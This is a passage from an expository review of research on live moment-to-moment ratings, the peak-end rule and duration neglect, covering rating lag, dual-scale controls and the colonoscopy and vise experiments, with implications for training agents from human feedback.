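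The setting may also affect ratings. Almost all the debate studies that Papastefanou reviews gathered their raters in one room, often a university auditorium. Papastefanou suspects that being in a group leads people with firm views to rate more emphatically and undecided people to press more often and less consistently. Live ratings had a smaller effect on the choice of winner when people rated at home than in one of the earlier group studies, but the samples and devices also differed. Researchers have since adapted the method for phones and the internet. *Breaking Out of the Lab* describes a smartphone dial that synchronises recordings automatically, and compares its users with a laboratory group during the 2013 German debate. *Validity and reliability of virtualized RTR measurement* concludes that an online version can complement laboratory studies.

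### Finding the lag and correcting it

According to Upham, ratings of music usually lag 1 to 3 seconds behind the music, and the delay varies with the listener and the musical feature they are responding to. Much of the other evidence comes from emotion recognition, where people trace the emotion in a recording so that a computer can learn to predict it. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of a collection of such traces. *PREFAB* reports that the lag in this kind of work is typically 1 to 3 seconds and occasionally 6.

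The usual way to estimate a lag is to slide the ratings back in time until they fit the events best. If $x_t$ is the strength of the event at second $t$ and $y_t$ is the rating, the estimate is the shift $k$ that gives the highest correlation:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \mathrm{corr}(x_t,\, y_{t+k}).$$

Suppose a sensor in the car measures a jolt while the passenger rates their discomfort.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
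|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A rough version of the calculation multiplies each jolt by the rating $k$ seconds later and adds up the products. The total is 0 for $k = 0$, 4 × 6 = 24 for $k = 1$, 8 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 64 for $k = 2$, 36 for $k = 3$ and 8 for $k = 4$. The largest total is at two seconds, which is the best estimate of the delay. The correction therefore moves the rating of 6 from second 5 to second 3, when the jolt began.

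Correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship. Some researchers instead maximise *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one series reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. If nobody has measured the events, researchers can still align raters with one another, but this corrects only differences in delay between raters, not a delay they all share.

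Any of these estimates can go wrong when the series change slowly. Upham points to *serial correlation*, meaning that each reading resembles the one before it. Two smooth curves can correlate well by chance, and trying a dozen shifts and keeping the best makes this more likely. A road with bumps every four seconds causes a different problem, because lags of two and six seconds fit equally well.

How much this matters depends on how the ratings are used. A constant lag of two seconds hardly affects the sum over a long ride, though reactions to the last two seconds aren't recorded. The final reading, which the peak-end rule relies on, then reflects a moment two seconds before the end. Averaging over people with different lags distorts the ratings more. If three passengers feel the same one-second jolt as a 9 but respond after one, two and three seconds, their average is 3 in each of those seconds.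 The sum is still 9, but the peak falls from 9 to 3. Shifting each passenger's ratings by their own lag before averaging would restore the peak.

Timing errors in ratings do the most harm when an agent learns from single steps. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a two-second error assigns the rating to a decision 20 steps away from the right one.

Shifting ratings by a fixed one to three seconds to correct for raters' lag improves the accuracy of systems that predict emotions from speech and faces, but no single shift is right for everything. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) let a model combine several delays when matching speech to people's ratings of it. The model needed at least 8 delay components for arousal (how excited or calm the speaker seemed) and 16 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was), whereas one delay would have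 been enough if the lag were constant. Delays of more than 7.5 seconds added nothing. Passages with laughter needed shorter delays, presumably because laughter is easy to recognise.

The same thing could happen in a car. A passenger might react to hard braking after one second, but take four to decide that the car is following a lorry too closely. Shifting all the ratings two seconds earlier would place the reaction to the braking one second before the car braked, and leave the rating for following too closely two seconds late. A learner trained on the shifted data would penalise whatever the car did just before braking, which may have been sensible. *GUIDE* risks this error because it assumes a constant delay, whereas TAMER can spread each signal over several recent steps.

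### Rating two things at once

Two controls would let a passenger rate their comfort and the car's decisions separately, provided they can use both while still paying attention to the ride.

Fayn and colleagues tested whether people can operate two scales at once. Sixty participants tried to match two numbers on a screen that changed every four seconds. In one condition they moved a mouse over a square grid, with one number on each axis, and in the other they used a pair of flight simulator levers, one for each hand. The grid is a common design for recording two feelings together, such as positive and negative ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people using the mouse started about 12 points further from the target after a change than people using the levers, and they closed the gap more slowly, by almost 3 points per second. More than nine in ten participants preferred the levers.

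The mouse also introduced unintended changes in the ratings. While only one of the two numbers was moving, the other rating should have stayed still, but its median standard deviation was 4.7 points with the mouse, compared with 0 with the levers. A researcher using the mouse data might conclude that two feelings rise and fall together when the link comes only from the rater's hand movements. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the levers helped, since they differ from the mouse in using two hands, having physical end stops and showing the two scales separately. Participants were also only copying numbers, which is easier than deciding how one feels.

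To see whether the extra scale interferes with judgment, the researchers showed a film scene that turned upside down for 25 seconds. Twenty people rated their confusion with one lever, twenty rated confusion and interest with two levers, and twenty rated both with a mouse. Average confusion differed by only 0.4 points between the one-lever and two-lever groups. The mouse group reported about 11 points more confusion than the one-lever group. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1 to 21 points, but the difference is still a good reason not to compare two rides that people rated with different controls.

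During a longer film of nearly 13 minutes, people reported being equally distracted whether they had one lever or two, with a median of about 2.2 out of 7. However, the studies had only enough participants to detect large effects. For the shorter scene, the data are compatible with a second scale raising or lowering the confusion ratings by as much as 10 points.

Hoeppli and colleagues reached a similar result with a trackball, a ball set in a fixed base that the user rolls to move a pointer. Their 32 participants, some in their twenties and early thirties and others aged 62 to 76, rated the pitch and volume of sounds, either together on a grid or one at a time. The number of scales had no significant effect on the ratings. Pitch was hard to track either way, with actual frequency explaining only 33 per cent of the variation in pitch ratings. Actual sound level explained 49 per cent of the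 variation in volume ratings.

In this experiment, too, one quality affected ratings of the other, and people rated louder sounds as higher in pitch. But they did the same when rating pitch alone, so the cause can't be a hand moving along two axes. People seem to hear loud sounds as higher, and better hardware would not change that. A passenger may likewise rate a noisy ride as rougher than a quiet one with the same vibrations.

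In another task, people rated the size of circles, and they gave a circle a higher rating when it followed a large one. This would happen if the hand were still moving from its previous position. The same effect should then have appeared in ratings of sounds, but it didn't, possibly because participants always did the sound task later and had more practice by then.

Both research teams compared one rating with two, and neither included people who watched or listened without rating. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether rating itself changes an experience or people's overall judgment afterwards.

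### Labelling only the turning points

Another way to spare people's attention is to ask for fewer ratings. *PREFAB*, from January 2026, does this for players who rate their own arousal on a replay of a game they have just played, so the ratings aren't live. The method has four steps:

1. A model predicts where the player's arousal rose and fell, using the game's log, the images on the screen and facts about the player such as age and favourite games. The model has learned from complete ratings by other players.
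2. The software finds the peaks and troughs of the predicted curve and cuts a five-second clip around each, merging clips that overlap.
3. The player rates only these clips.
4. The software fills each gap by continuing the average slope of the second half of the preceding clip.

The clips last five seconds because people need about three seconds to understand a scene, on top of their reaction time.

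Twenty-five people, 21 of them men, tried *PREFAB* on a two-minute shooting game. Each played three times and rated one session in full, one with *PREFAB* alone, and one with *PREFAB* and a preview of every clip. The clips covered about 68 per cent of the game on average, so rating them took about a third less time than rating everything. Previews doubled the viewing time, to as much as 136 per cent of the game's length. With previews, *PREFAB* saves time only if the clips cover less than half of the game, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions.

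Yet 16 of the 25 participants liked the version with previews best, against 7 for full rating and 2 for clips alone. With previews, they reported less mental and physical effort than in full rating and more confidence in their answers. Without previews, they found it stressful to react to a short clip because they lacked context. Several said that full rating was exhausting because they could never pause to think. For these players, the burden of continuous rating seems to have come more from the constant attention it required than from the time it took.

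The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. *PREFAB* reports a rank correlation of 0.69 with the full ratings and a concordance of 0.67, a stricter measure that reaches 1 only when two curves coincide. These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers took each player's complete curve, deleted the parts that the method would have skipped, filled the gaps and compared the result with the original. No one re-rated any clips, so the figures leave out any inconsistency between how a person rates a moment in an isolated clip and in a full replay. Participants judged the finished curves about equally accurate with previews and with full rating, but a group of 25 could easily miss a modest difference.

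Filling the gaps can also distort the overall level. Suppose arousal rises by 0.05 a second at the end of a clip, then levels off for the four seconds before the next clip. The software continues the slope and ends up 0.2 too high, on a scale where each clip's ratings run from 0 to 1. It then adds the next clip's ratings to this level, so the error carries forward. The turning points may still be in the right places, but a sum over the whole curve could be badly off. The method also assumes that peaks matter most, so people would still need to rate the whole episode in a study of whether memory follows the peak or the total.

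## Laboratory experiments on live ratings and later judgments

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested whether people's later judgments of an experience depend on the peak of their moment-to-moment ratings or on the total. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, they had people rate short films continuously and then judge each film as a whole.

### The film study

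Thirty-two students at the University of California, Berkeley, each watched 16 clips while moving a sliding knob to show how they felt. The knob controlled a row of 15 lights above the screen (seven red for negative feelings, one yellow in the middle and seven green for positive feelings), so viewers could check their rating without looking down. A computer recorded the knob's position every second. After each clip, viewers marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

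The experiment itself used twelve of the clips. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a long version and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. Each viewer saw the long version of half the clips and the short version of the others. Fredrickson and Kahneman chose clips with no plot and little change in content so that they could vary how long an experience lasted without varying what it was like.

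| Average | Pleasant, short | Pleasant, long | Unpleasant, short | Unpleasant, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in seconds | 36.5 | 110.5 | 28.8 | 84.2 |
| Most extreme live rating (−7 to 7) | 3.1 | 3.7 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Live rating over the last 10 seconds | 2.6 | 2.3 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Overall rating afterwards (0 to 100) | 50 | 53 | 55 | 65 |

Tripling the length of the pleasant films did not reliably change the overall ratings. Viewers rated the longer unpleasant films 10 points worse, but they also felt worse by the end, so length may have mattered only through its effect on their feelings. To check this, the researchers correlated each viewer's overall ratings with features of the live record, then averaged the correlations across viewers.

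| Correlation with the overall rating | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end added together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Length, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Once peak and end were the same, length made almost no difference, even though viewers had noticed it. On average, they estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

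A line of fixed length is a poor test of whether people add up their discomfort, since a score of 55 out of 100 can't triple. A second experiment avoided this problem by using rankings. Another 96 students watched the same clips without rating them live, then ranked the unpleasant ones for a videotape that should cause viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. Length matters for that purpose. Multiplying each film's length in seconds by its average final rating from the first experiment gives a rough total. The largest total for a short film is about 107, and the smallest for a long film is about 225. Students who added up their discomfort would therefore have ranked all three of their long films as worse than all three of their short ones, putting the two groups at least three places apart on average. The actual gap was 1.0 place among students who knew in advance that they would rank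 the films, and 0.5 among those who didn't.

Ranking without warning also changed which pleasant films people preferred. A film of a puppy playing with a flower ranked higher, while one of waves breaking on a beach ranked lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that these students judged the idea of a puppy rather than their feelings while watching the film. In the first experiment, the average live rating of the long puppy film had dropped slightly below neutral by the end. Memory can therefore differ from experience for reasons unrelated to peaks and endings.

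The researchers also point out that the long versions of the puppy and wave films received lower overall ratings than the short ones, although most of the extra footage was pleasant. Chance could easily explain this apparent violation of temporal monotonicity, because the gaps were only about 3 and 6 points between groups of 16 viewers, whose scores typically varied by around 20 points.

### When peak, end and mean coincide

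*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak-end effect on later evaluations was large (r = 0.58, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). It was stronger than the effects of an experience's beginning, least intense moment, trend and variability. Duration had essentially no effect. But the mean of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

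This last result makes the peak-end correlation harder to interpret. Suppose people judge episodes only by their mean, and the mean correlates with their judgments at 0.64. If the peak-end average correlates with the mean at 0.91, it will also correlate with the judgments, at about

$$0.91 \times 0.64 \approx 0.58,$$

even though nobody used it. The same calculation works in the other direction, so a correlation between judgments and the mean doesn't prove that people average.

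This problem is acute in the film study. For the unpleasant films, peak and end correlated at 0.91. If viewers had judged only by the peak, their judgments would still have correlated with the ending at about 0.91 × 0.76 = 0.69. The actual figure was 0.66, so there is no sign that the endings of these films had any effect of their own. For the pleasant films, peak and end correlated at only 0.69, and the same calculation gives 0.53. The actual figure was 0.70, so the ending did add something. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the mean live rating, but left it out because it offered no new information. It was very unlikely to offer any, because they had chosen the films for their steadiness.

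There is therefore strong evidence that people give little weight to duration when they look back on an experience, but weaker evidence that they give extra weight to the worst and last moments, beyond what those moments contribute to the mean. The distinction hardly matters for the two car rides, because ride B has both the better peak-end average and the slightly better mean. A passenger would choose ride B whether they remembered every minute accurately and averaged them or remembered only the peak and the end.

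To test whether people judge by the mean or the peak-end average, researchers need episodes that the two measures rank differently. A ride with discomforts of 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a mean of 3 and a peak-end average of 5. A ride with a constant discomfort of 4 scores 4 on both. People who judge by the mean will prefer the first ride, and people who follow the peak-end rule will prefer the second.

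### The same pain in reverse

Another solution is to reverse an episode, which changes its ending without changing its mean or peak. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, did this with pain in two experiments. In the first, 20 people received heat of 45 to 48 °C on the forearm for 10 or 14 seconds at a time. In the second, 40 people placed a finger in a vise behind a curtain. Ariely closed the vise until each person just began to feel pain, then added pressure that rose, fell, changed direction halfway or stayed constant over 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Each person went through all 21 combinations twice, once with continuous ratings and once without, and always rated the overall pain at the end.

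Because people use the scale differently, Ariely rescaled each person's overall ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Without live ratings, rising pressure scored 58.9 and falling pressure 48.3. Mean and peak pressure can't explain this gap of more than one standard deviation, because they were the same in both patterns. The live ratings from the other session followed the pressure closely, so it's also unlikely that the two patterns felt alike until the end.

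Duration affected people's ratings more in these experiments than in the film study. People rated longer trials in the vise as more painful, especially when the pressure changed during the trial. When the pressure was constant, they may have got used to the pain, so that the additional seconds hurt less.

Ariely then used seven features of each trial to predict the overall ratings. The rate of change in the second half was the best predictor, ahead of the peak, the final level and the mean. This ranking is less secure than the comparison of rising and falling pressure. Without live ratings, the standardised coefficients for the two rates of change were 1.06 and 1.58, and values above 1 usually mean that predictors are too closely correlated for a regression to separate their effects.

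### Do endings count because they come last?

Rising pressure both gets steadily worse and ends at a painful level, so reversing it doesn't show whether the last moment matters more than any other. A later series of experiments reproduced the findings usually taken as evidence for an end effect, and found that other processes could explain them. In those experiments, the end of an experience didn't get extra weight in later judgments simply because it came last.

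The end of an experience may influence overall judgments more because people believe it is the end than because it is recent. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which people talked to a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. They reported their feelings while watching a video of part of each conversation, and then gave their overall impression of the relationship. Feelings during the final conversation corresponded strongly to the overall impression for people who thought they had met for the last time, but not for those who expected to meet again, although the conversation was just as recent. Similarly, a household robot's last task before a performance review could carry more weight than the same task on another day.

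Memory explains only part of how people judge a sequence. Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, found that people's ratings of how pleasant a list of words was depended on the position of a negative item and on how easily they could recall it. But in another set of experiments, evaluations of sequences reflected more than what people could recall. Poor recall also can't explain the results of a study by Varey and Kahneman, which Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed. Its participants judged someone else's discomfort from a series of ratings at five-minute intervals, so they had no feelings of their own to remember. The peak and the end accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and duration for only another 3 per cent. This suggests that people rely mainly on the peak and the end even when they have the ratings. If so, showing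 a rater the complete record of an agent's run might not make their overall judgment behave like a sum.

Choices between episodes show a similar pattern. In experiments with unpleasant sounds, as in a well-known one with cold water, some people chose to repeat an episode that included all the unpleasantness of the alternative, plus more. Such choices are hard to explain if people add up the discomfort of each moment, but they don't prove that duration has no effect. Suppose a passenger scores the discomfort of each ride as its peak-end average plus half a point per minute. Ride A scores 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 and ride B scores 5.5 + 2.5 = 8, so the passenger still prefers ride B, even though each additional minute raises its discomfort score. Psychologists who defend duration neglect accept this point. They also expect people to give length some weight when an experiment draws attention to it, for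 example by presenting the same person with long and short versions.

### What live raters compare each moment with

Live raters have to judge each moment against something, even though they don't have to recall the whole episode. They may compare it with the moments before it, what they expected, or where things seem to be heading. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments mainly about memory.

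Live ratings can drift while nothing on the screen changes. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed the long films to 20 more viewers and asked after each film whether their feelings had changed and whether the content had. For the unpleasant films, viewers said their feelings had got worse in 72 per cent of answers and that the content had stayed the same in 83 per cent. The pleasant films had less consistent effects. Viewers said their feelings had improved in 54 per cent of answers and got worse in 21 per cent, although they said the content had not changed in 77 per cent.

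A scene that becomes harder to bear really is worse to watch, so this drift is an error only if the ratings are supposed to measure an agent's behaviour rather than how people feel. For example, a passenger might score a lane change lower in minute 40 than an identical one in minute 1, just because the ride has become tiresome. The 20 viewers could tell changes in their feelings from changes in the film when someone asked about both. So it may help to ask passengers how well the car is driving instead of how they feel, although this experiment didn't test that.

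Expectations also affect live ratings. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a study by Carmon and Kahneman in which people waited in simulated queues. People who joined an unusually short queue felt good, apparently because they hoped to be done soon. They kept feeling good for quite a while even if the queue moved slowly, until they gave up hope and their ratings turned sharply negative. Their later overall evaluations reflected only this final disappointment.

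A learner that treated these live ratings as rewards would give credit for the slow minutes at the start, because people in the queue were partly rating how they expected the rest of the wait to go. The same confusion between reward and expected return makes a robot prefer the detour with lukewarm coffee. The later evaluations have a different fault, since they leave out the pleasant part of the wait. Neither reliably measures how much time people lost.

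The influence of preceding moments is harder to test. Ariely argues that people adapt to what they have just felt, so no momentary rating can be independent of the past. Preceding moments did affect ratings in the circles experiment described earlier, where people rated a circle higher after a large one. In the vise experiment, the average live ratings rose and fell with the pressure as intended, which rules out gross distortions but not moderate ones. A better test would hold the pressure at the same middle level for several seconds after a rise and after a fall, so that people had time to catch up, and then compare the ratings. Without the pause, lag alone would make the ratings too low on the way up and too high on the way down.

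The starting position of the control also affects live ratings. In Ariely's experiment, the cursor began every trial at 50, and people took a few seconds to move it to the level they wanted. Ariely therefore discarded the first four seconds of every record, which is 40 per cent of the data in a ten-second trial.

Live raters could also report how the episode has been so far instead of how it is now. Fredrickson and Kahneman reject this possibility for their films. They argue that if viewers had used the knob to give a running overall rating, its final position would have matched their later overall rating, and knowing the peak would not have improved the prediction. But the peak still predicted the overall rating when the end was held constant, with a partial correlation of 0.44 for pleasant films and 0.28 for unpleasant ones. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because if viewers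 set the knob a little carelessly at the end, the peak could contain extra information about the overall rating even if they had been giving a running rating all along.

### How live ratings change the later judgment

Ariely's second experiment also tested for *reactivity*, which is when rating an experience changes the experience or how people later evaluate it. The same 40 people judged the same patterns of pressure with and without live ratings, in an order that varied from person to person.

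| Pressure | Overall pain without live ratings | Overall pain with live ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 58.9 | 55.2 | −3.7 |
| Falling | 48.3 | 51.4 | +3.1 |
| Falling, then rising | 56.3 | 54.6 | −1.8 |
| Rising, then falling | 51.7 | 52.0 | +0.3 |
| Constant, low | 35.0 | 36.0 | +1.1 |
| Constant, medium | 40.7 | 43.9 | +3.2 |
| Constant, high | 57.0 | 59.0 | +2.0 |

With live ratings, the gap between judgments of rising and falling pressure shrank from 10.6 points to 3.8. Ariely concludes that people drew on their live ratings when they judged the whole trial, and that this pulled their judgments towards the average of those ratings. The results for constant pressure fit this explanation less well. People judged all three levels more painful when they gave live ratings, and the increase was statistically significant for the medium and high levels. Perhaps paying attention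 to the pain made it harder to get used to.

Live ratings also weakened the effect of duration, making people's later judgments more like a mean and less like a sum. For someone who wants to measure a passenger's total discomfort, live ratings therefore correct one problem but make another worse, because the total depends on how long the discomfort lasts. Ariely leaves open whether the live ratings changed how people perceived and remembered the pain, or only the number they reported.

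*On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) proposes that live ratings affect later judgments by breaking an experience into parts. Its example is a play that becomes more enjoyable as it goes on, with momentary ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If people judge a single experience by averaging its mean and its final moment, the improving play scores (6.5 + 9) / 2 = 7.75, and the same play in reverse scores (6.5 + 4) / 2 = 5.25. If the play instead has three acts, and people judge each act in this way and then average the three scores, the improving play scores 4.75, 6.75 and 8.75 for its acts, or 6.75 overall, and the reversed play scores 6.25 overall. Dividing the play reduces the gap between the two versions from 2.5 points to 0.5.

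In the first experiment, 54 students listened to an annoying sound that grew louder, grew softer, or switched from one to the other halfway through. Each student heard every pattern both with and without silent breaks. Some students also gave live ratings.

| Overall annoyance (0 to 100) | Patterns ending louder | Patterns ending softer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sound | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
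| Sound with breaks | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
| No live ratings | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| Live ratings | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |

Breaks halved the effect of the pattern, and live ratings reduced it by about a third. The separate effects of live ratings on louder and softer endings are borderline, since the reported p-values correspond to one-sided tests, but the overall reduction in the pattern's effect is clear. A silent break also gives the listener some relief and makes the trial longer, so the division into parts may not be the only reason breaks reduced the effect.

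The second experiment removes this difficulty because all its trials lasted equally long. In it, 120 students answered questions about how they would like to invest, then watched four portfolios supposedly chosen to match their answers. Each portfolio appeared as a bar that rose and fell on a screen, and the students rated how satisfied they were with their performance as investors. For some students the bars moved smoothly, and for others they jumped in five steps. Both the steps and the live ratings again reduced the effect of the pattern.

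If live ratings change later judgments only by dividing an experience into parts, they should have less effect when the experience is already divided. Neither experiment found reliable evidence of this, although both may have been too small to detect it. People may also simply remember their live ratings and use them in their later judgments. Ariely is an author of all these experiments, so the evidence would be stronger if other researchers had also found the effect. The film study offers only a loose check. Length had about the same small effect on judgments of the unpleasant films whether viewers rated them live (a correlation of 0.26) or only knew that they would have to rank them later (0.24). But the films were so steady that live ratings could not have weakened the effect of a trend by much.

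Reactivity also complicates the finding by Alaybek and colleagues that the mean of live ratings predicts later judgments as well as the peak and end do. When the same people give both, rating an experience live may lead them to base their later judgment on the average of their live ratings. To find out how passengers would judge a ride they hadn't rated live, a study would need some passengers who give no live ratings.

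### From feelings to competence

All these participants reported on their own feelings, which they know better than anyone else, or on results they could read off a screen. Someone who judges an agent's competence can be wrong. For example, a comfortable passenger might not notice that the car has missed its exit. The films, sounds and vises involved no decisions to evaluate. Even in the investment experiment, which comes closest to judging performance, the students watched patterns that the researchers had set in advance and didn't see anyone make decisions.

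A rule that misrepresents total pleasure or pain may still be a sensible way to judge competence. The final state of a kitchen matters more than how it looked halfway through the cleaning, so an owner who emphasises the ending may be judging the robot correctly. Someone who hires a robot for the next year has good reason to care whether it is getting better or worse. The length of a task can also be irrelevant, since a longer road doesn't make a driver less skilled. But ignoring time is a mistake if a robot takes twice as long as necessary to clean a kitchen.

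The episodes were also short. No film clip in the main comparison lasted much more than two minutes, and no trial in the vise lasted more than 40 seconds. People had little time to lose track of what happened, learn how an agent works or get tired of rating it. They could not intervene, whereas a trainer who gives live feedback can change what the agent does next.

Reversing an episode could still help researchers study how people judge competence, if the order of events doesn't affect how well the agent did. Suppose a robot delivers ten unrelated parcels and drops two. Researchers could show one group of raters a recording in which it drops the first two and a second group a recording in which it drops the last two, and tell both groups that the order was random. If the second group rates the robot as less competent, the difference can't be due to the robot's success rate or to any real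 trend in its skill. Half of each group could also rate every delivery live, to see whether this reduces the difference as it did for pain and noise.

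## Field studies with repeated prompts in daily life and medicine

The film and vise episodes lasted seconds or minutes, but an owner may live with a household robot for months, which is too long to rate continuously with a dial. To collect live ratings over such periods, researchers use experience sampling, usually with several prompts a day.

### How experience sampling works

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used the method to test the peak-end rule on 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. Their study had five steps:

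1. For four weeks, participants received four or five prompts a day by email or through a phone app, most of them at random times.
2. At each prompt, they rated how happy they felt from 1 to 6. In two of the four samples, the question was about their latest activity or conversation in the past hour.
3. The researchers discarded careless answers and people who had answered too rarely.
4. They calculated the mean of each person's ratings, and noted the highest rating (the peak) and the last one (the end).
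5. After the four weeks, participants judged their happiness as a whole, and the researchers checked how well the mean, peak and end predicted that judgment.

Random times keep people from preparing for the question. They also prevent the mean from describing only, say, lunch breaks.

A dial would have recorded every moment, whereas four prompts between 9 am and 6 pm miss nearly all of the day. Suppose a robot's vacuuming annoys its owner for ten minutes during those nine hours. The chance that at least one of four random prompts falls within the ten minutes is

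$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{540}\right)^4 \approx 0.07.$$

A study that takes the highest recorded rating as the peak will therefore tend to understate how much peaks matter.

The mean is safer, but only if people are equally likely to answer at good and bad moments. Suppose an owner gets 100 prompts, 80 while the house is calm (discomfort 2) and 20 while the robot is in the way (discomfort 7). The true mean is 3. If the owner answers 90 per cent of the calm prompts but only 30 per cent of the others, the researchers receive 78 answers, which seems a good response rate, but their mean is 2.4. In two of the samples that Scharbert and colleagues used, Android phones showed the survey when people activated the phone, which probably favours moments when they have a hand free. Missed prompts also make the end harder to measure, since someone's last answer may date from hours or days before the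 study finished.

### Pain ratings every minute

Medical procedures avoid most of these gaps because they are short enough to prompt patients every minute, and patients can hardly leave partway through. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded the pain of 154 patients during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and of 133 patients during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Every 60 seconds, patients moved a marker on a computer screen to show how much pain they felt. Within an hour after the procedure, they judged its total pain. Kahneman and colleagues report that the colonoscopy patients gave another evaluation a month later.

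Patients' judgments of total pain correlated strongly with the worst rating and with the ratings from the last three minutes. *The problem with retrospective reports* (2011), a blog post that discusses the study, reports correlations of 0.64 for the peak and 0.44 for the end. Procedures varied a lot in length, yet patients did not remember the long ones as particularly aversive. This is a harder test of duration neglect than the overall ratings in the film study, because patients had to judge *total* pain, which should increase with time.

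The correlations with the peak and the end are harder to interpret. LitCharts' guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes two colonoscopies, one that lasted 8 minutes and ended at its worst pain, 8 out of 10, and another that lasted 24 minutes. The last three minutes make up more than a third of the short record but only an eighth of the long one. A painful ending therefore also raises the mean in a short procedure, so the end and the mean are hard to tell apart here too.

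The lengths of the procedures were not randomly assigned, either. If doctors took longer because they worked more gently, long procedures would involve less pain per minute, and length could seem not to matter even to patients who added up their pain. An experiment can rule this out. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) later reported a randomised trial with 682 patients that tested whether doctors could use the pattern to change how people remember the procedure.

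### What the peak and end add to the mean

To separate the peak and end from the mean, researchers predict people's later judgments from all of them at once:

$$\text{remembered} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{mean} + b_2 \cdot \text{peak} + b_3 \cdot \text{end}.$$

If people remember the average, $b_2$ and $b_3$ should be about zero. If they follow the peak-end rule and nothing else, $b_1$ should be.

According to Scharbert and colleagues, most earlier field studies had fewer than 80 participants, too few to detect small effects. Some that found large effects, including one on vacations by Geng and colleagues, had not taken the mean into account. The new study was much larger. At the end, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". In three of the four samples, participants also either rated their happiness over the past four weeks or estimated their average answer to the prompts.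 The table shows how much of the variation between people's later judgments each set of predictors explained.

| Later judgment | Mean alone | Mean, peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Happy in general (1,889 people) | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks (411) | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Average answer to the prompts (374) | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The mean accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. Adding the peak and end significantly improved the prediction only for happiness in general, by 2.4 percentage points. Because that question is about life in general rather than the four weeks, someone who feels better lately than they did a month ago may reasonably give recent days more weight when answering it.

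These small gains don't show that peaks are unimportant. The average person's highest rating was 5.5 on a scale that stops at 6, so peaks differed little between people. People who answered more prompts also had more chances to record a 6. When the researchers used the best week and the last week instead of single ratings, the prediction improved significantly for all three questions, though by less than 1.5 points. But as Scharbert and colleagues acknowledge, a week's ratings are hard to separate from the mean in a regression, because they make up a quarter of all the ratings and correlate with the mean at nearly 0.9.

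The researchers had also planned to test two definitions of the peak, the happiest rating and the most extreme rating in either direction, and to focus on whichever predicted better. The happiest rating did. Choosing the definition this way slightly favours the peak-end rule, so its small gains may be even smaller than they appear.

A bigger problem for comparing agents is that all these figures compare people. A cheerful person, or one who tends to give high ratings on any scale, will rate highly both at the prompts and at the end. That makes the mean of the prompted ratings a good predictor of the final rating even if the person remembers little about the four weeks. The film study avoided this by correlating judgments within each viewer, across films. An owner choosing between two robots is like one of those viewers, because the choice depends on how that owner remembers one robot compared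 with the other.

### Good and bad feelings

A smaller study, with 222 participants, did compare each person's days with one another. Over five weekdays, participants received eight prompts a day and rated three good feelings (active, enthusiastic and proud) and three bad ones (upset, nervous and distressed). They also looked back on each day in the evening and on the whole week at the end. The mean of a day's prompted ratings was again the strongest predictor of the evening judgment. The worst moment improved the prediction somewhat for bad feelings, the best moment improved it less for good feelings, and the last moment of the day added little or nothing for either.

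The same researchers then analysed a larger data set, the National Study of Daily Experiences, to see whether people remember good and bad weeks in the same way. American adults with an average age of 56 answered questions by telephone on seven consecutive evenings. Each evening they reported how much of the time they had felt each of 27 feelings since the last call, and on the final evening they also answered the same questions about the past week. The next table gives the weights of the mean, peak and end in predicting the remembered week. A weight of 0.2 means that the remembered feeling rises by 0.2 standard deviations when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

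| Remembered week | Mean | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, good feelings (164 people) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| App, bad feelings (164) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Telephone, good feelings (1,812) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Telephone, bad feelings (1,812) | 0.63 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

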